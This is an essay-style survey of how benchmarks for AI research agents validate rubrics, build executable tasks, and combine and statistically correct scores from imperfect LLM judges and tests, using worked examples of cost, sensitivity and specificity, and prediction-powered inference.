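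A more accurate judge wouldn't solve this. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office jobs. With the benchmark's checklists, the model Astra 6.2 reached the same overall verdict as the regular judge in 178 of 180 cases. Without them, on a different set of runs, it did so only 70% of the time. A model that follows a checklist this closely will probably follow a mistaken one too.

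Errors can be common even in standards written by experts. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, that estimated 29% of the reference answers in biology and chemistry were untrustworthy. Those answers are short, and a 16-item checklist has more places for a mistake.

For their own benchmark of 161 questions about scientific images, Lau and colleagues had a second expert, and often a third, answer each question without seeing the original answer. They kept a question only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus. This can expose an original answer that is wrong. Double annotation of the kind used in RuVerBench would miss the error, because two people who apply the same wrong criterion will agree. Each attempt took 16 minutes on average. Repeating a CylindFormer repair would take far longer, but a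 second expert could read the paper, list the features that a faithful repair must preserve, and compare that list with the checklist.

Builders can also trace each criterion to its source. For every check in CoworkerBench, Barres and colleagues recorded where the agent could have learned what to do, such as a contract or an email. Software confirms that the cited item exists, but a person has to decide whether it supports the check. ARE-bench also labels its items by source, and 15 of the 20 items in the CylindFormer checklist come from the paper or earlier decisions. Tracing each item is more thorough than EXP-Bench's manual check, which compared a task's overall objective with its paper. Such tracing would catch the miscopied margin but not a misprint in the paper.

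### Known right and wrong answers

When the builders do have a correct solution, they can check the rubric by grading that solution. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, did this for software fixes. If a correct fix fails a criterion, either the criterion demands too much or the judge has misread the code, and the two faults need different remedies. The check can't reveal a missing requirement, because a correct fix also passes a rubric that leaves out half the task. It also may not ensure that unusual solutions are graded fairly. Among fixes that passed the software tests, Gerek and colleagues' rubrics gave higher scores to those that resembled the reference fix.

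Deliberately wrong solutions test whether the criteria are strict enough. Barres and colleagues wrote 690 of them for 100 tasks, each designed to fail particular checks. In one task, the agent works for a television station and must not offer an advertiser a new time slot until the sales manager agrees. The wrong solution promises the slot without that agreement, and the judge must mark the check as failed. An empty submission can't test this rule because it contains no promise. The wrong solutions triggered 92.8% of the 566 checks, leaving about 41 untested. ARE-bench could use the CylindFormer repair that passed 16 items in the same way, since any new judge should fail it on the same four items it failed before.

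Other benchmarks use looser versions of this test. *FinProBench* (2026), which covers financial work, requires each rubric to score a professional's document above deliberately degraded copies. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026) grades successful, partly successful and invalid attempts at scientific simulations before accepting a task. Its experts also run a complete reference solution, so its tasks are not text-only.

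Having people do the tasks can uncover faults that reviewers miss. Barres and colleagues put 54 professionals in the agent's place on 36 tasks. The participants disputed 79 failed checks, saying they had met them. An audit of the records found that the judge was right on 43, partly right on 30 and wrong on two, and that the other four checks were unfair. Three of the unfair checks came from one task, in which a simulated manager ordered and then approved the act that the checks forbade. The benchmark's checklists had already been through test runs and several rounds of review.

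One reviewer is not enough to find such problems. When a CoworkerBench reviewer judged a situation unrealistic, the other reviewer of the same task agreed only 30% of the time. *FrontierScience* (2026) had at least two experts independently review each research question and its rubric, followed by another expert review. Questions were dropped if the writer and a reviewer couldn't agree. Reviewers also need specific things to look for. For the rubrics in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), human annotators checked that each item was necessary, possible to evaluate and distinct from the others. The check for distinctness might have flagged the two CylindFormer items that an agent failed because of a single altered distance formula.

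There are fewer ways to validate a task based on an open research problem, because there is no published method to trace and a second expert can't quickly solve the problem. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists proposed new research directions in two or three sentences, and Claude Opus 5 expanded each into a task and a rubric. The scientists then reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. Their review can establish that a rubric reflects what they meant to ask for, but nobody will know whether a correct answer would satisfy it until someone finds one.

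## How much research can be checked by running code, and at what cost

Nobody can write a reference program for an unsolved problem. For published findings, a program usually exists, but outsiders often can't get it or run it. To turn a finding into a task with executable ground truth, a benchmark builder needs the original code and data, a working software environment, enough computing power, and a result that comes out the same each time.

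### From a published finding to a task that runs

Several recent studies measure how many papers get past one or more of these steps. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) used a language model to look for code in about 55,000 papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tried to run 100 code packages from papers at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) summarise attempts by 67 teams to reproduce 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. *Works on My QPU* (2026) covers quantum computing, and *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) covers researchers' Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code with its output.

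| Step | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code released | 47% of machine-learning and vision papers from 2025 share training or test code | Hicsonmez and colleagues |
| Code released | 58% of software-engineering papers link to a working package with something to run | Muttakin and colleagues |
| Code released | 27% of quantum-computing papers link to an accessible repository | *Works on My QPU* |
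| Data available | The final dataset is fully available for 75% of psychology articles | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Environment rebuilt | 40 of 100 software-engineering packages run fully, and 24 run in part | Muttakin and colleagues |
| Environment rebuilt | 71.5% of notebooks with no list of required software run after an automatic set-up | *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* |
| Affordable computing | No general figure | |
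| Published result obtained | 14 of the 40 packages that run fully | Muttakin and colleagues |
| Published result obtained | 58% of psychology articles from the final dataset, 28% from the raw data | Brodeur and colleagues |
| Result stable | 138 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks give the same verdicts in three runs | *Veritas* |

These percentages come from different fields, so multiplying them down the table would be meaningless. For software engineering, one study covers most of the steps. If the 100 packages are typical of the 58% of papers that have something to run, about 23% of all papers have code that runs fully, and about 8% have code that also reproduces the published results. Because only 14 packages reproduced their results, the 95% confidence interval for the 8% figure is wide, from about 5% to 13%.

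A benchmark builder could probably use more than 8%, because a task needs only one reproducible result and another 16 packages reproduced some of theirs. The two developers who ran the packages also gave up on most stubborn problems after four hours. Twelve of the 40 working packages produced output that the developers couldn't compare with the paper, because nothing explained how to interpret it.

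Hicsonmez and colleagues' counts for five machine learning conferences total 18,029 papers in 2025. They could download a repository for 58% of these papers, but about a fifth of the repositories contained no training or test code. (The CylindFormer repository, which held only a README, is an example of this kind.) Only 39% of the papers shared code for training a model, which a benchmark of training experiments would need. That share fell at all five conferences from their previous editions, including from 47% to 36% at NeurIPS. Estimates also depend on the search method. For 2024 papers at three of these conferences, an earlier count that looked for links only in abstracts found code for 20%, while the full-text search found it for about half.

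A paper can still be replicated from scratch when its code is missing. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, and the rate rose to 85% when the authors helped. But this approach requires a new program for every paper, which would be too much work for most benchmark builders.

The drop from 58% to 28% in psychology shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The teams usually managed to run the final analysis but had more trouble reconstructing the earlier steps, in which the authors had cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed variables. A benchmark that starts from the final dataset skips those steps, which include many of the decisions a reviewer would most want to question.

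Much of the code that fails to run has ordinary faults. The 20% Statistician's *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026) lists missing files, badly specified file paths, and values that the shared code never calculates. Coding agents can now repair many such faults, as Claude Code did throughout SocSci-Repro-Bench, so the share of packages that run depends partly on who tries to run them. Agents are less dependable on AI research code, which often needs particular combinations of hardware and software. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) found that agents frequently failed to rebuild the environments this code needs, mostly because of missing dependencies and incompatible versions.

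Agents can also check much of a field at once. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran 4,452 economics packages through an automatic workflow, which flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). A discrepancy may affect only one number in an appendix, so 78% is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions. A benchmark builder would still have to find out which of the flagged results are sound.

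Getting enough computing power is the step with the least evidence. Hicsonmez and colleagues name long run times and large numbers of expensive GPUs as obstacles but don't estimate how many papers they affect. Some of the computation may be avoidable, since Schwartz and colleagues made a calculation in 496 of the economics articles more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy. Such speedups are unlikely to help with work like the EXP-Bench paper that needed 55,000 GPU hours.

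### Research that drops out

Whole kinds of research disappear along the way, although a program can often still check some part of them:

| Kind of research | Why it drops out | What a program could still check |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | There is no experiment to rerun | A proof, if someone has written it in a language that a computer can check |
| Private or proprietary data | Outsiders can't get the data | The scoring of any predictions that the authors release |
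| Very large training runs | Repeating them costs too much | A smaller run, or the scoring of saved outputs |
| Laboratory work | The experiment happens outside the computer | The analysis of the recorded measurements |
| Study design | The main choices come before any code | A simulation of how well the design would detect an effect |
| Negative results | Researchers publish them less often, and builders favour prominent papers | Everything, if the code and data are public |

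Company research often can't be checked by running code because the material is proprietary. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on automating the engineering of recommendation systems, answers "No" to the NeurIPS conference's question about open code and data, and describes only what it can without releasing proprietary assets. NeurIPS allows this, and reviewers can't reject a paper merely for withholding code unless the code is central to the contribution.

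If authors released saved outputs, some of the proprietary and very expensive work could also be checked by running code. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their models' predictions with the code that scores them, so that a reviewer can recalculate the published figure without training anything. In a trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and up to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch scoring mistakes and miscopied numbers, but not invented predictions or a model that had trained on the test data.

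### How the selection affects scores

In SocSci-Repro-Bench, for example, selection left 54 papers, about a sixth of the original pool. Alizadeh and colleagues searched for papers in 13 subject areas, mainly in leading general science journals, partly because those journals are more likely to require authors to share code and data. They kept the top 25 results of each search, up to 325 papers in all. They then removed papers that lacked usable data or code, used a language other than R, Python or Stata, or had code that didn't reproduce enough of the results.

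If a benchmark keeps a share *f* of papers and an agent succeeds on a share *a* of those, its success rate on the whole pool must lie between

*fa* and *fa* + (1 − *f*).

Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the 54 papers. With *f* = 1/6, its success rate on the whole pool could be from 13% to 96%. On the excluded papers, success might mean repairing the code or correctly reporting that the result can't be reproduced. The rate for the whole pool is probably below 78%, because incomplete packages are harder to work with. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that their benchmark likely overestimates performance in ordinary research.

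Selecting runnable work also favours certain fields and well-known papers. Digital Science's *Researchers more than twice as likely to share data* (2026), an analysis of more than 44,000 articles in *Nature Communications*, found much more data sharing where a research community had established practices for it. A benchmark of runnable work will overrepresent those communities. In machine learning, papers with public code average more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Language models have therefore probably been trained on more text about them, which makes an agent more likely to have memorised the answer.

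Text-only benchmarks also have selection problems. ARE-bench, for example, uses records from researchers who already work with AI agents and agreed to share them. But it can include research design and replies to reviewers, which a benchmark of runnable papers would have to leave out.

### Building a task and grading an attempt

A benchmark builder pays once to build and validate a task, then pays again each time an agent attempts it. If building costs *B* and each grading costs *G*, the total for *n* attempts is

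*B* + *nG*.

For executable tasks, *B* includes the time spent on packages that turn out not to work. Muttakin and colleagues spent about 650 hours on their 100 packages, or 6.5 hours each. Only 14 reproduced their results in full, so the total comes to about 46 hours per full reproduction.

Builders can reduce this time by trying only well-documented packages. Packages did much better than the rest if they described the project, the system requirements, the installation, the commands to run and how to verify the results. The published percentages fit a group of just seven such packages, of which six ran and five reproduced their results. At 6.5 hours per package, that would be about nine hours per successful reproduction. But this approach would exclude the other 93 packages, so the fastest way to build an executable benchmark makes the selection problem worse.

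Here is a rough comparison for the data augmentation task, with an expert's time valued at $100 an hour, in line with PaperBench's estimate for human graders. The authors' script takes nine hours to find and validate. The rubric takes 60 hours to write and costs $10 to apply, which was the price of grading on Code-Dev. The other prices are invented.

| Standard and grading method | Building | Each grading | Total for 10 attempts | Total for 1,000 attempts |
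|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding copied from the paper; a language model compares | $10 | $1 | $20 | $1,010 |
| Detailed rubric; a language model grades | $6,000 | $10 | $6,100 | $16,000 |
| Authors' script; a program compares the reported numbers | $900 | $0 | $900 | $900 |
| Authors' script; the grader also reruns the agent's code | $900 | $30 | $1,200 | $30,900 |

Copying a sentence is cheapest for a small evaluation, but nobody has checked that the sentence is true. Building a careful text-only rubric costs far more than reusing a script. Even if each attempt requires rerunning the agent's training, the script stays cheaper than the rubric until the 255th attempt. The rubric would be cheaper for a paper whose code took weeks to repair or whose training cost thousands of dollars per run.

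Executable tasks also need upkeep. *EnvAgent* (2026) points out that hand-built environments have to be maintained as the software they depend on changes. A written rubric may contain errors, but it doesn't stop working when a library changes. An executable task that worked for its builders may also fail elsewhere. *Veritas* set up 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and had to exclude half. The reference solution failed the task's own tests in 22 cases and produced no verdict in ten, and one environment wouldn't build. On 70 scientific tasks from a related benchmark, TB-Science, the reference solution earned full marks on 40. Some of these failures may be due to the set-up used in *Veritas*, but anyone who reuses a benchmark faces the same risk.

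### Tests written by language models

If language models could write reliable tests, building an executable task would take much less work. *SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected 37,737 repositories of scientific code and made 200 tasks from them, each requiring a model to write one function. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote the tests, and the team kept a task only if the original function passed. Two reviewers examined 40 of the test suites and found no issue with 34 and minor faults in six, such as missing edge cases or checks that were too loose. The 95% confidence interval for the share without issue is about 71% to 93%, so about 14 to 58 of the 200 suites may have such faults.

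The review is weaker evidence about false fails. The reviewers checked that the tests covered the written requirements and accepted the original function, but the procedure did not include writing a different correct function and running the tests on it. The best model solved only 12.3% of the tasks on the first attempt, and some of the failures could come from tests that require a detail of the original code. The tasks are also narrow, because Sun and colleagues used only self-contained Python functions and replaced outside libraries with simple stand-ins.

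Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) validated the generated tests in *Zero2Repo* more thoroughly. In this benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a whole software project from written requirements. Language models write both the requirements and the hidden tests. An adapted version of the original project must pass the tests, while versions with deliberate defects, an empty project and solutions that use forbidden shortcuts must all fail. In each round of validation, a strong agent also attempts the task, and the tests are reviewed for anything they check that the requirements omit.

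Repeating the validation was worthwhile, because only one of the first 11 tasks passed in a single round and the others took two to four. One test suite had accepted a program that broke an explicit rule against reading or writing files. After the automatic rounds, an author still inspects each task for one to two hours, which would cost $100 to $200 at the rate used above.

The tasks may still have faults. None of the 18 combinations of model and agent program solved the navigation filter, one of the 17 tasks, although the best attempt passed 316 of its 320 tests. If the strong agents all failed the same few tests, the requirements may leave out something those tests check. Yang and colleagues haven't yet published which tests each agent failed.

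Running the agents also costs money, even when grading is free. Zero2Repo uses tests instead of an LLM judge, but running the best agent on the 17 tasks cost $81, and the runner-up cost $196.

Both benchmarks start from working code, so they make executable tasks easier to build but don't bring back the research that dropped out earlier. *Veritas* addresses the harder case, in which a coding agent must write a verifier, the program that grades attempts, without seeing any solution. The agent gets the task, its starting files, a list of the evidence the verifier will be able to read, a library of rules for fields such as law and finance, and nine principles. One principle is that a correct attempt must pass even if it looks different from the expected solution.

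One TB-Science task asks for a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. Whoever writes the verifier has no recordings of a damaged plate. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so a placeholder that always returned the centre passed. The Veritas verifier altered signals from a healthy plate to imitate damage at three chosen points, then required the program to locate each one to within 3 cm. The placeholder failed this test and the reference solution passed.

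On the 39 usable TB-Science tasks, the generated verifiers agreed with the official ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, while the best of seven ordinary agent programs reached 0.47. On Terminal-Bench, the generated verifiers' kappa was 0.47, and most of their errors were failing correct solutions. They rejected 97% of empty attempts but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, so an agent that solved every task could score below 50%.

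The official verifiers tended to err in the other direction. In Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one. One verifier for a survival analysis searched the agent's script for certain text patterns without running it, and passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. The LLM judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks when it graded the same answer twice.

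Generating a verifier costs little. On a set of customer-service tasks, Veritas used about 1.7 million input tokens per task, most of them cached, and 43,000 output tokens. At the prices Yang and colleagues list for Gemini 4 Argon, that would cost about 80 cents, compared with at least $100 for an expert's inspection. A builder with a reference solution can run each new verifier on it and discard those that reject it. On Terminal-Bench, this would have removed more than half. Without a reference solution, someone has to read the verifier closely or solve the task, which is still expensive.

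## How to combine executed and text-only results

A benchmark that covers planning and writing as well as runnable experiments produces both kinds of result. Suppose it has 80 executable tasks and 20 text-only ones, because the builders found plenty of working code but could afford only a few careful rubrics. An agent truly succeeds on 70% of the executable tasks and 40% of the text-only tasks. The builders can report this in several ways:

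| Method | Formula | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | *E* and *T* | Readers can use two numbers | No overall order when each agent leads on one score |
| Pooled average | (*n*ₑ*E* + *n*ₜ*T*) / (*n*ₑ + *n*ₜ) | The number of tasks reflects their importance | The easiest tasks to build dominate |
| Chosen weights | *wE* + (1 − *w*)*T* | *w* is the executable share of the research that matters | A few noisy tasks may carry most of the weight |
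| Conjunctive score | Share of tasks that pass both checks | Every task has both checks | Correct work fails more often |
| Error correction | (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1) | The grader's error rates are known and stable | A wrong error rate biases the result |

Here *E* and *T* are the scores on executable and text-only tasks, and *n*ₑ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of tasks. In the last row, *p* is the share of work the grader passed, and *s* and *c* are the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

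Reporting executed and text-only scores separately keeps the most information, and neither is a good substitute for the other. On PaperBench, for example, o1's code-only and full scores correlated at only 0.48. But someone choosing between two agents may still want a single number.

### Pooled averages and chosen weights

In the example, the pooled average is (80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.40) / 100 = 64%. If the builders then use a language model to generate 100 more executable tasks of the same difficulty, the average rises to 67%, even though the agent has not improved. The pooled score therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the builders could easily make.

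A laboratory could instead weight the two scores by the mix of its own work. If runnable experiments make up 30% of that work, the agent's score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 49%. That share is hard to estimate. Survey, design and writing account for 55% of ARE-bench's checklist items, but that figure partly reflects how finely the builders divided each kind of work. A record of how researchers spend their time would be a better guide.

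Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, had to average very different tasks. Their suite combines 11 benchmarks in four categories, and the overall score gives each category the same weight:

| Category | Test problems | Weight if pooled | Weight in the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature understanding | 617 | 32% | 25% |
| Code and execution | 982 | 51% | 25% |
| Data analysis | 239 | 12% | 25% |
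| End-to-end discovery | 80 | 4% | 25% |

The DS-1000 benchmark supplies 900 short data-science coding problems. They would make up 47% of the score if every problem counted equally, but they make up only about 8% of the published score. In the published score, an end-to-end task, in which the agent carries a research idea through to code and a report, counts about 34 times as much as a DS-1000 problem.

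The choice greatly affects the results. The suite's own agent, Asta v0, scored 53.0% overall, while a simple general-purpose agent running on GPT-5 scored 44.0%. Pooling all the problems would give them about 62% and 60%, cutting the lead from nine points to about two.

Equal category weights keep DS-1000 from dominating the score, but they are a judgement, since nothing shows that each category makes up a quarter of research. They also increase the influence of LLM judges. Programs grade 59% of the problems, but judges determine about 69% of the published score.

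The *AstaBench update* (2026) from Ai2, which built the suite, shows that one judged category can decide the overall ranking. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led overall with 58.0% to GPT-5.5's 52.9%, but GPT-5.5 scored higher in three of the four categories. Opus's 5.1-point lead must therefore come entirely from the fourth, end-to-end discovery, where it had to be more than 20 points ahead. Ai2 acknowledges that a Claude model judged that category. This doesn't show that the judge favoured Claude, but experts would need to regrade some of both agents' reports to rule it out.

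### Requiring work to pass both checks

A conjunctive score can combine executed and textual checks only if the same task has both, so it can't combine an executable task on image recognition with a text-only task on study design.

When work can be checked both by running it and by judging its text, requiring it to pass both checks is a good way to prevent false passes. Suppose a test and a judge each pass 95% of correct work, while the test rejects 90% of incorrect work and the judge rejects 80%. If their errors are independent, 2% of incorrect work passes both, compared with 10% for the test alone. The share of correct work that passes also falls, from 95% to about 90%.

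Adding many more requirements can make the score too low to be useful. Bragg and colleagues point out that an agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). On EXP-Bench, so few runs passed every check that Kon and colleagues could barely distinguish the agents. Average step scores would separate agents better, but they give credit for unfinished research.

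### Correcting for the grader's errors

The epidemiologist Walter Rogan and the statistician Beth Gladen published the correction formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It comes from solving the earlier equation for a grader's raw score, *p* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ), for the true success rate θ:

θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 50% of an agent's text-only work, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is

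(0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40.

The judge overstated the agent's success rate by 10 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explains that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. This judge would overstate any rate below 80% and understate any rate above it, which makes weak and strong agents look more alike.

Correction also makes the estimate less precise. With perfect grading of *n* independent items, the variance of the estimated success rate is

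θ(1 − θ)/*n* = 0.24/*n*.

With the judge, the observed pass rate has a variance of 0.25/*n*. Dividing by 0.75 to correct the rate means dividing its variance by 0.75², which gives

0.25 / (0.75² × *n*) ≈ 0.444/*n*.

Even when the judge's error rates are known exactly, 100 judged items therefore carry about as much information as 54 perfectly graded ones (0.24/0.444 = 0.54).

Whether the judge is good value depends on its price relative to a rerun. In the earlier cost comparison for the augmentation task, applying a rubric cost $10 and rerunning the agent's code cost $30. At those prices, $1,000 buys either 100 judged results, which are worth 54 perfect ones, or 33 reruns, which are worth at most 33. If reruns still cost $30, the judge stops being the better buy above about $16 per result.

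Including the cost of building the task reverses the comparison. Ten attempts cost $6,100 with a detailed rubric and $1,200 with the authors' script and reruns, and the script gives about nine times as much information per dollar. But these calculations apply only to work that either method could grade, and adding more executable tasks would not show how well an agent designs a study.

### When the error rates are wrong

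The correction is only as good as the error rates. If the judge's specificity on these tasks is really 0.70, the same 50% pass rate corresponds to a true success rate of

(0.50 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.31.

Someone who assumes 0.80 will still report 40%. Grading more items makes the reported interval narrower but doesn't move it towards the truth:

| Number of items | Reported 95% interval | True rate |
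|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% to 53% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 36% to 44% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 39% to 41% | 31% |

If the specificity is uncertain, it is better to report results for a range of plausible values. A range of 0.70 to 0.90 gives true rates from 31% to 47%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly estimates success rates under limits on how bad the judge can be.

Small errors in specificity matter most when success is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on 164 pairs and used it to correct the results for a set of 65,704. The model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. If it labelled 5% of a large set as similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. One more mistake among the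 94 dissimilar pairs would lower that to under 1%. A research benchmark that agents almost never pass has the same problem.

### Correcting test results

The formula also applies to executed tests, because they make errors too. Aggarwal and Hu's figures for SWE-bench Verified allow a rough estimate of how often. The leading entries scored 75% on average, but about 15 points of that came from incorrect work, and up to a third of the failures, or about 8 points, may have been correct. If all 8 points were correct, the true success rate would be about 60 + 8 = 68%, the tests' sensitivity would be 60/68, or 88%, and their specificity would be 17/32, or 53%.

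These figures give the tests a lower specificity than the judge in the worked example. The estimate is rough because looser tests also accept some incorrect work, but it shows that an executed score can need as much correction as a judged one.

These error rates would give absurd results for a weaker agent. With a raw score of 50%, its corrected score would be

(0.50 + 0.53 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.53 − 1) ≈ 7%.

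The agent is unlikely to be that bad. Tests probably reject a weak agent's plainly broken code more reliably than a strong agent's near misses, so their specificity depends on which agent wrote the code. The specificity of judges can vary in the same way.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without first estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey sampling.

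In a benchmark, a judge grades everything cheaply, and experts regrade a random audit sample. The benchmark builder then adds the average difference between the experts' and the judge's grades in the audit to the judge's average on the remaining items:

corrected score = judge's average + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade).

Suppose there are 1,200 text-only items, and experts regrade 200 of them:

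| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 76 | 24 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 96 |

The judge passed 100 of the 200 audited items and the experts passed 80, so the average difference is −0.10. If the judge passed 500 of the other 1,000 items, the corrected score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The uncertainty has two sources, the 1,000 judged items and the 200 audited ones. In the audit, the expert's grade minus the judge's is −1 for 24 items, +1 for four and 0 for the rest, so it has a variance of 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13. The standard error is

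√(0.25/1,000 + 0.13/200) = 0.030.

The 95% interval is therefore about 34% to 46%. Four methods that could use the same audit give the following results:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | 40% | 3.5 points | 33% to 47% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 40% | 3.8 points | 32% to 48% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | 3.0 points | 34% to 46% |
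| PPI++ | 40% | 2.6 points | 35% to 45% |

The correction from the previous sections does worse here than ignoring the judge, because the audit gives only rough estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than that correction in large samples.

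*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by adjusting how much the judge's grades count:

corrected score = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other items − judge's average in the audit).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 uses only the experts' grades. The best value in the example is 0.6. Tuning λ matters more when the judge is poor. If the judge's sensitivity were 0.80 and its specificity 0.60, the ordinary method would have a standard error of 4.1 points, worse than the 3.5 from the experts' grades alone, while PPI++ would have a standard error of 3.2.

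Experts alone would need about 364 grades to match the precision that PPI++ reaches with 200 expert grades and the judge. If each grade took 2.2 hours, as expert reviews did in the MechEvalAgent study, using the judge would save about 360 hours of expert time. The 200 expert grades in the audit would still take 440 hours.

A judge isn't always accurate enough to save work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the sensitivity and specificity correction to beat human grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must be at least 85% for the correction to have any advantage. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

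### Choosing the audit sample

These calculations assume that the audited items are a random sample. People checking a benchmark often read only the failures, to see whether the agent was graded unfairly. In the example, reviewing every item the judge failed would correct the false fails and raise the score from 50% to 52%. The true rate is 40%, so this check would make the score less accurate.

Whole tasks are usually easier to audit than scattered checklist items, since the expert has to understand the work first. But items from the same task tend to pass or fail together. If there are *k* items per task and their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

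1 + (*k* − 1)ρ.

With 16 items per task and a correlation of 0.1 between items in the same task, the design effect is 2.5, so 200 audited items give only as much information as 80 independent ones. The builders should calculate the uncertainty by task instead of treating every item as a separate observation.

The experts should also grade without seeing the judge's verdict, and at least two should grade some of the same items. The usual formulas treat the experts' grades as the truth, and an audit can't reveal an error that the experts and the judge share.

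### Audits of work that nobody can run

In an audit, the builders can get a trusted grade for an executable task by running the code carefully and inspecting the result. Text-only tasks have no such result, so the builders must either pay experts to regrade them or assume that the judge makes the same errors on them as on executable tasks, where its verdicts are easier to check.

The assumption needed depends on the method. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 on both kinds of task, and the agent succeeds on 70% of the runnable ones. The judge would pass 72.5% of the runnable work, overstating the agent's success by 2.5 points. If the judge passes 50% of the text-only work, subtracting the same 2.5 points would give 47.5%, which is 7.5 points above the true rate of 40%. The judge's average error is larger on text-only tasks because the agent fails more of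 them, so there is more failed work for the judge to pass by mistake.

The sensitivity and specificity correction would give the right answer, 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore recommends it when the audited items have a different success rate from the rest. Although less precise, it is the better choice for carrying a judge's error rates over from runnable tasks.

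But the judge's sensitivity and specificity may also change between runnable and text-only tasks. Of the 18 models that Peng and colleagues tested as judges, 17 were less accurate on coding trajectories than on research reports. PaperBench's judge was most accurate when it could read a program's output, which a text-only task may not provide. Builders could make the comparison fairer by hiding the runnable tasks' output from the judge. Those tasks would still come from research with working public code, which may be better documented than other research.

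Checking the assumption takes almost as much work as the audit it was meant to replace. To distinguish a specificity of 0.80 from 0.70, experts would need to identify roughly 100 incorrect text-only submissions, which would give a standard error of 4 points. If 60% of submissions are incorrect, they would have to grade about 170 to find that many. A smaller audit could still expose a very poor judge, but it could easily miss a 10-point error in specificity.

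Most research on these methods uses tasks with clearer answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), for instance, simulates human audits on multiple-choice questions with known answers. It assumes a representative sample and a judge with stable behaviour, and it doesn't fully model open-ended work. When experts disagree about an answer, as they did about many research proposals in TASTE, a statistical correction can estimate how often they would approve of the agent's work but not how often they would be right.

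### Ranking agents

If a judge has the same error rates for every agent, its raw scores rank the agents correctly on average, but with smaller gaps between them. Correcting every score with the same two error rates restores the gaps but can't change the order.

The trouble starts when the judge grades one agent's work more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the model Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but most of the estimates were badly wrong:

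| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with a separate audit of each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the wrong result worse, because the formula divides by Youden's *J* (*s* + *c* − 1), which was only about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ gave the right order but exaggerated the lead.

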